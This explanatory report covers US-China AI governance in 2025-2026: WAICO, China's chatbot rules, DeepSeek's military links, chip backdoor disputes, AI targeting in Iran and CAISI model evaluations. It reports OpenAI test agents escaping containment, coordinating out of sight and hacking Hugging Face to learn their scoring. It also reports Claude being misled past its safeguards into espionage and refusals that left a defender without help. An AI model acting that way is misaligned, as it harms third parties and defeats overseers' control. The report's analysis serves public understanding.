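China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the plan as a thirteen-point road map covering safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but the essay calls the proposal "light on logistical and administrative details".

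A year later, on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping announced the organisation's creation at the same conference. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi said China was answering the call of the Global South. Most of the Chinese proposals dealt with development and access, but Xi also spoke about losing control of AI. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

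Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", probably referring to the United States. Sun (2026), the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, was blunter in August in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, contrasting multilateralism with a "law of the jungle" that would let a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources. Sun also claimed that China, as a responsible major country, "always delivers on its promises".

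### What the new organisation can do

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists all 37.

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July | Joined by early August |
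|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 13 | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | 10 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Dominica |
| Europe | 2 | Georgia |

The members include democracies such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, as well as Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar. The United States, Japan, India and every EU country did not join. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's people. Based on current population figures, the share is closer to 40 percent, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the 37 countries' population.

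By December the organisation had largely yet to start work. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first member to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members. Guo added that China would push for the organisation to start operating, as reported by 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Казаков (2026) in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

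Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC describes three priorities: helping countries build AI capacity, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions any power to inspect developers, test models or punish a member. In *WAICO emerges* (2026), the Hungarian law scholar Hárs calls WAICO the first international organisation created to regulate AI, but these functions would give it few means of doing so.

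Its influence is more likely to come through standards, training and equipment. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if only WAICO members received them, each member other than China would get an average of about 27 a year. Chinese technology may have a larger effect. Yao reports that a Malaysian company already runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, which gives Malaysia an alternative to American suppliers, though Yao warns generally against creating new forms of dependency.

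WAICO is also in tension with Beijing's insistence that the UN should lead. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system. In 2025 China had joined the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in rejecting fragmentation and duplication in global AI governance. Chinese officials answer that WAICO will support the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, though, as Hárs points out, he did not expressly endorse it.

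### China's binding rules

China has binding national rules on AI, and the United States has no comparable national law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

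Under a technical document from February 2024, providers must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. They must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95 percent of those sampled. Providers use another 500 questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, to check that the model does not refuse too much, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept much of this approach.

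Censorship is central to these tests. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", including content that might undermine state power or the socialist system. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list of 31 risks does not include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

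The rules therefore support only part of Beijing's claim. They protect Chinese users from some harms, such as discrimination and misuse of their personal information, and they give officials experience checking models before release. They also require every provider to help the state suppress political speech, a requirement that other countries have good reason not to copy. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public, although a dangerous model could do harm before its release.

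The American government also tries to influence what models say, but much less. An order Trump signed in July 2025 requires models sold to federal agencies to be free of "ideological" bias. A company can ignore the order if it gives up those sales, whereas a Chinese company cannot lawfully offer an unregistered chatbot to the public.

### Severe risks and voluntary promises

China addresses the most severe risks mainly through guidance. Version 2.0 of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sun cites the framework and the Interim Measures as evidence of China's record, and says China is "accelerating law-making" on AI.

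In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by a state-linked industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their safety work. These commitments resemble those that Western companies made in Seoul, but the Seoul signatories also promised to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable.

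Chinese researchers can test for severe risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an evaluation of recent Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory set a "yellow line" for early warnings and a "red line" for intolerable risks. It found that several models had crossed yellow lines, but none had crossed a red one. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended that American and Chinese officials discuss this kind of work.

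Chinese developers publish less about their safety work. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded eight companies on safety. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, and gave grades in the D range to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and two American ones, Meta and xAI. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so they may understate what Chinese companies do in private, but other countries cannot rely on undisclosed safety work.

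The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) acts as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of universities and research institutes with no legal power to make companies submit models for testing. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned of "existential risks" from models that learn to deceive people. The association gives foreign researchers a contact in China, but it cannot make commitments for the Chinese government.

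### How far to believe Beijing

MIRI's memo collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists to show that China has been willing to discuss AI governance since at least 2017. In January 2025, for example, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless AI competition to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. The memo is good evidence against the common claim in Washington that China has no interest in AI safety.

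MIRI's collection of Chinese statements is weaker evidence of what China would do. It places scientists' warnings beside those of officials, although scientists such as Yi Zeng do not speak for the government. It also does not compare the statements with China's conduct. None of the quoted officials says which limits China would accept on its own companies or whether it would let foreigners verify compliance.

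*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a discussion published by the Slovak institute CEIAS, presents more sceptical views. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" means governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law" and, in practice, deference to state control of information. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a way to group together what China was already doing with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

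Caster's criticism fits China's domestic rules well. As a criticism of WAICO, it is still partly a prediction, because the organisation has not yet adopted any standards. Caster himself calls China's leadership "more aspirational than impactful". Hárs offers some support for the criticism, noting that the early statements about WAICO did not discuss human rights.

MIRI and Caster could both be right. A party that wants to control information has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls, so Xi's warnings may well be sincere. But people who all fear losing control of AI can still disagree about who should control it and what they may do with it.

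### Would global rules help authoritarian states?

This is the more convincing half of the American argument. China wants each government to govern AI according to its national conditions, and organisations where authoritarian states have many votes may adopt standards that suit those states. Chinese companies' proposals on facial recognition showed how this could happen through technical work that few people follow.

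But refusing to take part is a poor remedy. The American vote against the UN panel did not stop it from starting work. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the foreign policy magazine India's World, argues that Washington is "rapidly retreating" from setting global norms, and that Beijing hopes to win the Global South's support for a "state-centric" vision of technology.

International rules also do not have to favour authoritarian states. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty is based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States has not ratified it.

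The claim that rules slow useful AI is harder to test. The European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act, partly because companies complained about the burden, which gives Washington's argument some support. But Chinese companies have had to register their chatbots since 2023 and have still produced some of the world's best open-weight models. They might have moved faster without the rules, but the shortage of chips has probably held them back more. The global measures that Washington has rejected so far are a summit statement and a scientific panel, and neither could delay a product.

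### American rules at home

Hárs's claim that the United States is "vehemently against any regulation on AI" is too strong. Under the AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Several states have gone further. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

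These laws deal with catastrophic risks more directly than China's Interim Measures do. The Trump administration can take little credit for them. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a proposed moratorium on such laws.

The administration's own approach changed in 2026. On 29 September the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

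The Accord brings federal policy closer to what many safety researchers wanted, and outside auditors could be a stronger check than the pledges by Chinese companies. But companies signed the Accord voluntarily, and as of early December it is too soon to know what the auditors will see or publish. The Accord is also a domestic arrangement, so it gives China no assurance unless the audit results are public.

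Washington has shown that it will intervene forcefully when it sees a threat. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. This intervention is hard to reconcile with Vance's warnings about excessive regulation. Blablová thinks such "confusing and rapidly changing policies" may make China look to other countries like the more predictable partner.

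### What other countries think

At the Shanghai conference, China welcomed all countries to join WAICO, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). About 80 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives. By November, about one in five of the world's governments had joined. Far more had voted for the UN's scientific panel, which suggests that many governments want international work on AI but don't want China to lead it. Some non-members may just be waiting to see what WAICO does.

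In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 adults outside the United States, how much they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share across the countries who trusted the European Union to do so was 53 percent, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

Therefore, neither government had persuaded most people abroad, although the United States was ahead. Pew asked about regulation, so its results do not show whose technology people would prefer to use or whose companies they considered safer. Pew also finished its fieldwork before China proposed WAICO, and it surveyed only four of the countries that later joined: Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa.

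## 2025 and 2026: Military AI, cyberattacks and runaway agents

While the two governments argued over global rules, AI systems were used in espionage and in a war, and in July 2026 American AI agents carried out a break-in that nobody had ordered. Most of these events gave one government evidence against the other, but officials did not always use it. The break-in was the best documented of these events, but it drew one of the mildest responses.

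### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" helped China's armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. According to the Reuters story, which NDTV carried as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official also alleged that DeepSeek was sharing user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had tried to evade American chip controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official declined to say whether the company had succeeded in evading the controls.

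The main evidence for the military charge was that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Chinese defence industry. Reuters could not verify those records. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show what the company did, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and the PLA can run them without the company's help or knowledge. Researchers linked to the PLA had already built a military chatbot on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, although Meta was not a Chinese military supplier.

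The official anticipated this objection and said DeepSeek's support went "above and beyond" open access to its models. This claim is the important part of the charge and has the least public evidence. The official said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, but the story doesn't name the institutions or describe the services.

A later Reuters investigation, published by NDTV in October 2025 as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, showed the PLA's use of the models in more detail. Reporters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen PLA tenders that year indicated the use of DeepSeek, and only one mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered combat support vehicle. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield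 scenarios in 48 seconds, and that this would take human planners 48 hours.

Reuters could not confirm the university's claim or establish that all the products existed. The documents are still good evidence that the Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models and has begun to, but they do not show that DeepSeek's staff helped. A State Department spokesperson answered Reuters' questions by repeating the June accusation almost word for word.

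The evidence on chips is mixed. Three people told Reuters that DeepSeek had acquired Nvidia H100s after Washington banned their sale to China, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had claimed. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used H800s it had bought lawfully.

Beijing replied on 26 June 2025, when the Defence Ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said China objected to "any slander and smear", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025). In those remarks Zhang did not address the procurement records or say whether the PLA used DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips or its handling of user data.

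Nine Republicans in Congress asked Hegseth to put DeepSeek on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military, according to Han in *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to China military-linked firms*. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used. He relied on documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia, according to Nellis (2026) in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. If Moolenaar is right, an American company contributed to what American officials were condemning.

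The administration was more cautious. In June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of several departments had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had held off on the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who welcomed the delay. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian responded by repeating the complaint that Washington overstretches the concept of national security.

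The delayed listing supports both sides' arguments. The committee's approval suggests that officials with access to classified information found the case against DeepSeek convincing. But if the company really was helping a rival army, suspending the listing to improve relations is hard to explain on security grounds alone. The suspension gives some support to Beijing's view that these lists are also bargaining tools.

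### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The next major charge came from a company, Anthropic, which announced on 13 November 2025 that hackers had used its AI model Claude to attack roughly thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The company said in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

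The campaign was new because Claude did most of the work, 80 to 90 percent by Anthropic's estimate, while people chose the targets and stepped in at a few important decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of the work. Claude sometimes reported passwords it had invented or presented public information as secret. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

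There is little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic could see how its own product was being used and it was embarrassing to admit that hackers had used it in attacks. Its claim about who was responsible is harder to assess. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, notes that the company did not name the targets or disclose how it had identified the hackers. Anthropic is also not a neutral witness, because it competes with Chinese developers and has campaigned for strict chip controls.

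A reporter asked Lin Jian about the charge the next day. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics but called such accusations groundless, and said China "opposes hacking activities" and fights them in accordance with the law. Lin had a fair point about the lack of public evidence, but his denial was weak because he called the accusation groundless while saying he didn't know its details.

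Beijing makes similar charges on similar evidence. In August 2025 the Cyber Security Association of China described two American cyberattacks on China and counted more than 600 attacks by foreign state-level groups on important Chinese institutions in 2024. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented this as fresh proof of American hacking. Outsiders can't easily check that count or Anthropic's attribution. Both governments spy on each other's networks, so only the automation was new in the Claude case.

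Lin could have replied instead that an American model had done most of the hacking. Claude was a closed model from a company known for its safety work, and its safeguards failed. This shows that keeping the model closed did not stop attackers from using it, though it does not excuse whoever ran the campaign.

### The H20 and the charge of hidden backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had said it would allow H20 sales to resume, after halting them in April.

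The regulator noted that American legislators had called for advanced export chips to include tracking functions, and claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. A week later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should not have them.

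The first argument was accurate. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The White House's AI Action Plan, published eight days before the summons, also recommended exploring location verification. But both concerned future chips, so neither was evidence of what was inside the H20.

Location verification is also much more limited than a backdoor. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

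Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres of the server. In practice it would be closer, because signals in optical fibre travel slower than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time to respond. This check gives the chip's rough location, but it does not let anyone read the chip's data or turn it off. A kill switch would need a separate mechanism, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had a location check or a kill switch.

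Later reports made Chinese suspicions look less far-fetched. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were in the shipments, not in Nvidia's chips, so they do not confirm the charge. In December it emerged that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

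Beijing's Global Initiative on Data Security had asked governments to judge data security on evidence, but the Chinese regulator did not meet that standard with Nvidia. It inferred a danger from what a foreign government might require of the company, much as Washington had done with Huawei. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since its officials were urging companies to buy fewer H20s, which would help Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

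The dispute could hinder any future agreement between the United States and China to limit the compute used for dangerous AI projects. The two countries would need some way to check where large numbers of chips were, and location verification is one of the more promising methods. Washington has promoted it as a way to keep chips out of China, and Beijing has treated it as a form of sabotage, so it may be harder to propose as a neutral tool.

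### AI targeting in the war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Maven, a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

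A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people work at once and planners prepare target lists in advance, so each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention. But the pace still raises doubts about how carefully anyone could check each one.

The part AI played at Minab is still in dispute, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. All three could be true. If an old record wrongly marked a school as a military building, software could have passed the error along faster than people could catch it, but a slower process might have failed too. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes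 the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard on its own. A commander who approves a strike based on a bad record can keep formal control and still kill the wrong people. The American declaration of 2023 also called for measures such as testing, training and oversight by senior officials. Minab does not prove that the military ignored those measures, but publishing the investigation would be the obvious way to show that it had followed them. Instead, in his June 2026 memorandum, Trump accused unnamed competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight.

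China's Defence Ministry, as well as its press, criticised the American military's use of AI. In March the ministry's spokesman Jiang Bin warned that unrestricted military use of AI would weaken ethical restraint and accountability in war if it gave algorithms power over life and death. He also invoked the film *The Terminator*. The ministry was clearly holding the United States to a standard of human control. But Beijing objected to the war mainly as an attack on Iran's sovereignty.

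State media covered a wider range of complaints. *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？*, an article from the Sichuan provincial outlet 川观新闻, described the US-Iran conflict as the first in which large AI models were central to military command. In June, China Military, the Chinese armed forces' English-language site, republished a Global Times article, *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), about AI-generated videos from the White House that set American airstrikes to popular social media effects. The article focused on the videos' tastelessness, which is a fair complaint but a much less serious matter than the deaths at Minab.

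China wants many of the same capabilities. The papers and patents that Reuters reviewed describe systems for recognising targets, coordinating drones and speeding up the decision to strike. Chinese defence leaders have promised to keep weapons under human control, but they publish too little for anyone to check whether they are keeping that promise. In August 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesman said China would "gradually" build an intelligent military system, according to *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Three weeks before the war began, both the United States and China declined to endorse a non-binding statement on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain.

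### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts one of the world's largest collections of AI models, said it had suffered a cyberattack. It said the attack had been driven "end to end" by an autonomous system of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, but did not say whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

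OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities in what it called a highly isolated environment. The agents escaped onto the internet and exploited a vulnerability while looking for information that would improve their test scores. The evaluation organisation METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI said the attack had compromised no customer data, and it paused parts of its testing.

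The evidence here is far stronger than in the other cases because the company responsible has admitted what happened and an outside body has examined it. A critic could fairly blame the American government for letting companies test such systems without binding federal safety rules, though nobody suggests that it ordered the attack. Chinese rules have the same gap, since the Interim Measures would not have covered an internal test like this one.

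Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to analyse data from the attack, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Leading American models had refused to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker.

Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion and used GLM-5.2 for the investigation afterwards, as EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) makes clear. Several reports, including Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), exaggerated the model's role by crediting it with containing the attack.

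The episode exposed a weakness in the American models' safeguards, which blocked the victim of an attack from getting help. But an open-weight model that helps defenders without checking who they are may also help attackers. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, rightly argued that closed models are not inherently safer. The Claude espionage campaign supports this argument, but that does not mean open models are safer.

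### Why Beijing held back

Chinese comment on the break-in came mainly from state media and scholars, and neither the Foreign Ministry nor the Defence Ministry appears to have made a formal accusation over it. The state media were also restrained. The Global Times article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) praised the Chinese model and quoted experts who said that "blocking technology and building barriers" could not deal with global AI risks. In August, Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, discussed how defenders could spot dangerous behaviour when many agents work together.

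Beijing has not explained its restraint, but the timing suggests some reasons. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI. By late July, American officials were threatening Chinese developers with sanctions, and ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) presented the use of GLM-5.2 as a new argument in that debate. A story in which Chinese technology helped an American company was more useful to Beijing than another accusation. It supported the case for open-weight models and left foreign customers to judge OpenAI for themselves.

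Official criticism would also have been risky for China. Chinese companies are building similar agents and disclose less about their testing, so one of them could easily cause the next accident. If the Chinese government had called OpenAI's accident proof of American irresponsibility, it would then have had to apply the same standard to itself. The Defence Ministry may have felt freer to criticise military AI in March because the United States was using it deliberately, in a war that China opposed.

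### What the events changed

Before 2025, much of the argument about dangerous AI was about what systems might do in the future. By August 2026, officials could point to an espionage campaign run largely by a model and to hundreds of agents that attacked a company without instructions to do so. Both governments now have a harder time claiming that their country's AI is safe because its developers are responsible.

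The Hugging Face case also gave the two governments a practical reason to talk. For several days the public knew that agents had attacked the company but not whose agents they were. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital or power company instead, Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to American computers and might reasonably have blamed the American government. An early message from Washington, with technical details that China could check, might prevent such a dangerous mistake. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel for such warnings, although the timing alone does not show that the break-in caused the agreement.

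Warnings would help less with deliberate attacks, because a government that had ordered an espionage campaign would not report it and might even pass it off as an accident. Joint work on testing would also be limited. Engineers in both countries need better ways to keep agents inside a test environment, and they could share some of those methods at little risk. They are much less likely to share the tests themselves, which can reveal what a country's models can attack.

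Military AI may be the hardest subject, because both armed forces see speed as an advantage. In July 2026 the head of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research called for the two countries to hold practical talks on it, according to *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026). The two presidents later reached a further understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions.

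Any warning system also depends on companies reporting incidents to their governments quickly. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports would be far too long if an escaped agent were attacking a Chinese power grid.

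## 2025 and 2026: Washington's charges against Chinese models and companies

In 2025 and 2026 American officials accused Chinese AI developers of releasing unsafe models and of building them partly by copying American ones. Government testers supplied most of the evidence on safety. Much of the public evidence of copying came from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

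On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 models. According to NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

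The most worrying results concerned hijacking, in which an AI agent obeys an attacker's instructions contained in something it reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

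R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models when asked what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called "politically sensitive questions".

Hijacking endangers whoever is using the model, while jailbreaking mostly endangers other people. A hospital that uses DeepSeek to sort invoices should worry about hijacking, but it can largely ignore the model's answers about Taiwan.

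The political slant also varies by language. Later that year, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This pattern looks more like compliance with China's censorship rules than an attempt to persuade foreigners.

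CAISI used different American models to judge DeepSeek V3.1's ability and its cost. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than V3.1, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, performed about as well as V3.1 for 35 percent less. Both comparisons are legitimate, but together they made DeepSeek look worse, because a hasty reader could conclude that one American model was both much better and much cheaper.

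Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested only one company's models. CAISI itself called the results preliminary and said its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", MeriTalk reported.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford makes open models with the usual restrictions removed, so he has a stake in the argument, but some of his objections are good. He argued that the evaluation blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the open-weight models on one's own computer, which does not. He also pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spying, and objected to CAISI's private benchmarks because outsiders cannot check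 them.

Hartford was wrong that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, although it included only one other open-weight model, gpt-oss. Private benchmarks have the advantage that developers can't train their models on the answers. Running a model locally does not prevent hijacking. If the agent can send email, an attacker may still be able to make it send out private files.

### CAISI's evaluations in 2026

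CAISI's later evaluations were more detailed and less flattering to American companies. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The testers estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners do with students and exam questions:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

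They then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months in its own paper, according to CFR, an American think tank. V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report than on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some of them were private.

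CAISI's finding on cost had reversed. It looked for an American model that was neither much weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token (a token is a word or part of a word). Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. An office that existed only to promote American products would be unlikely to publish that result.

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and described its safeguards and security as "mixed". None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. When software tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones.

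GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models.

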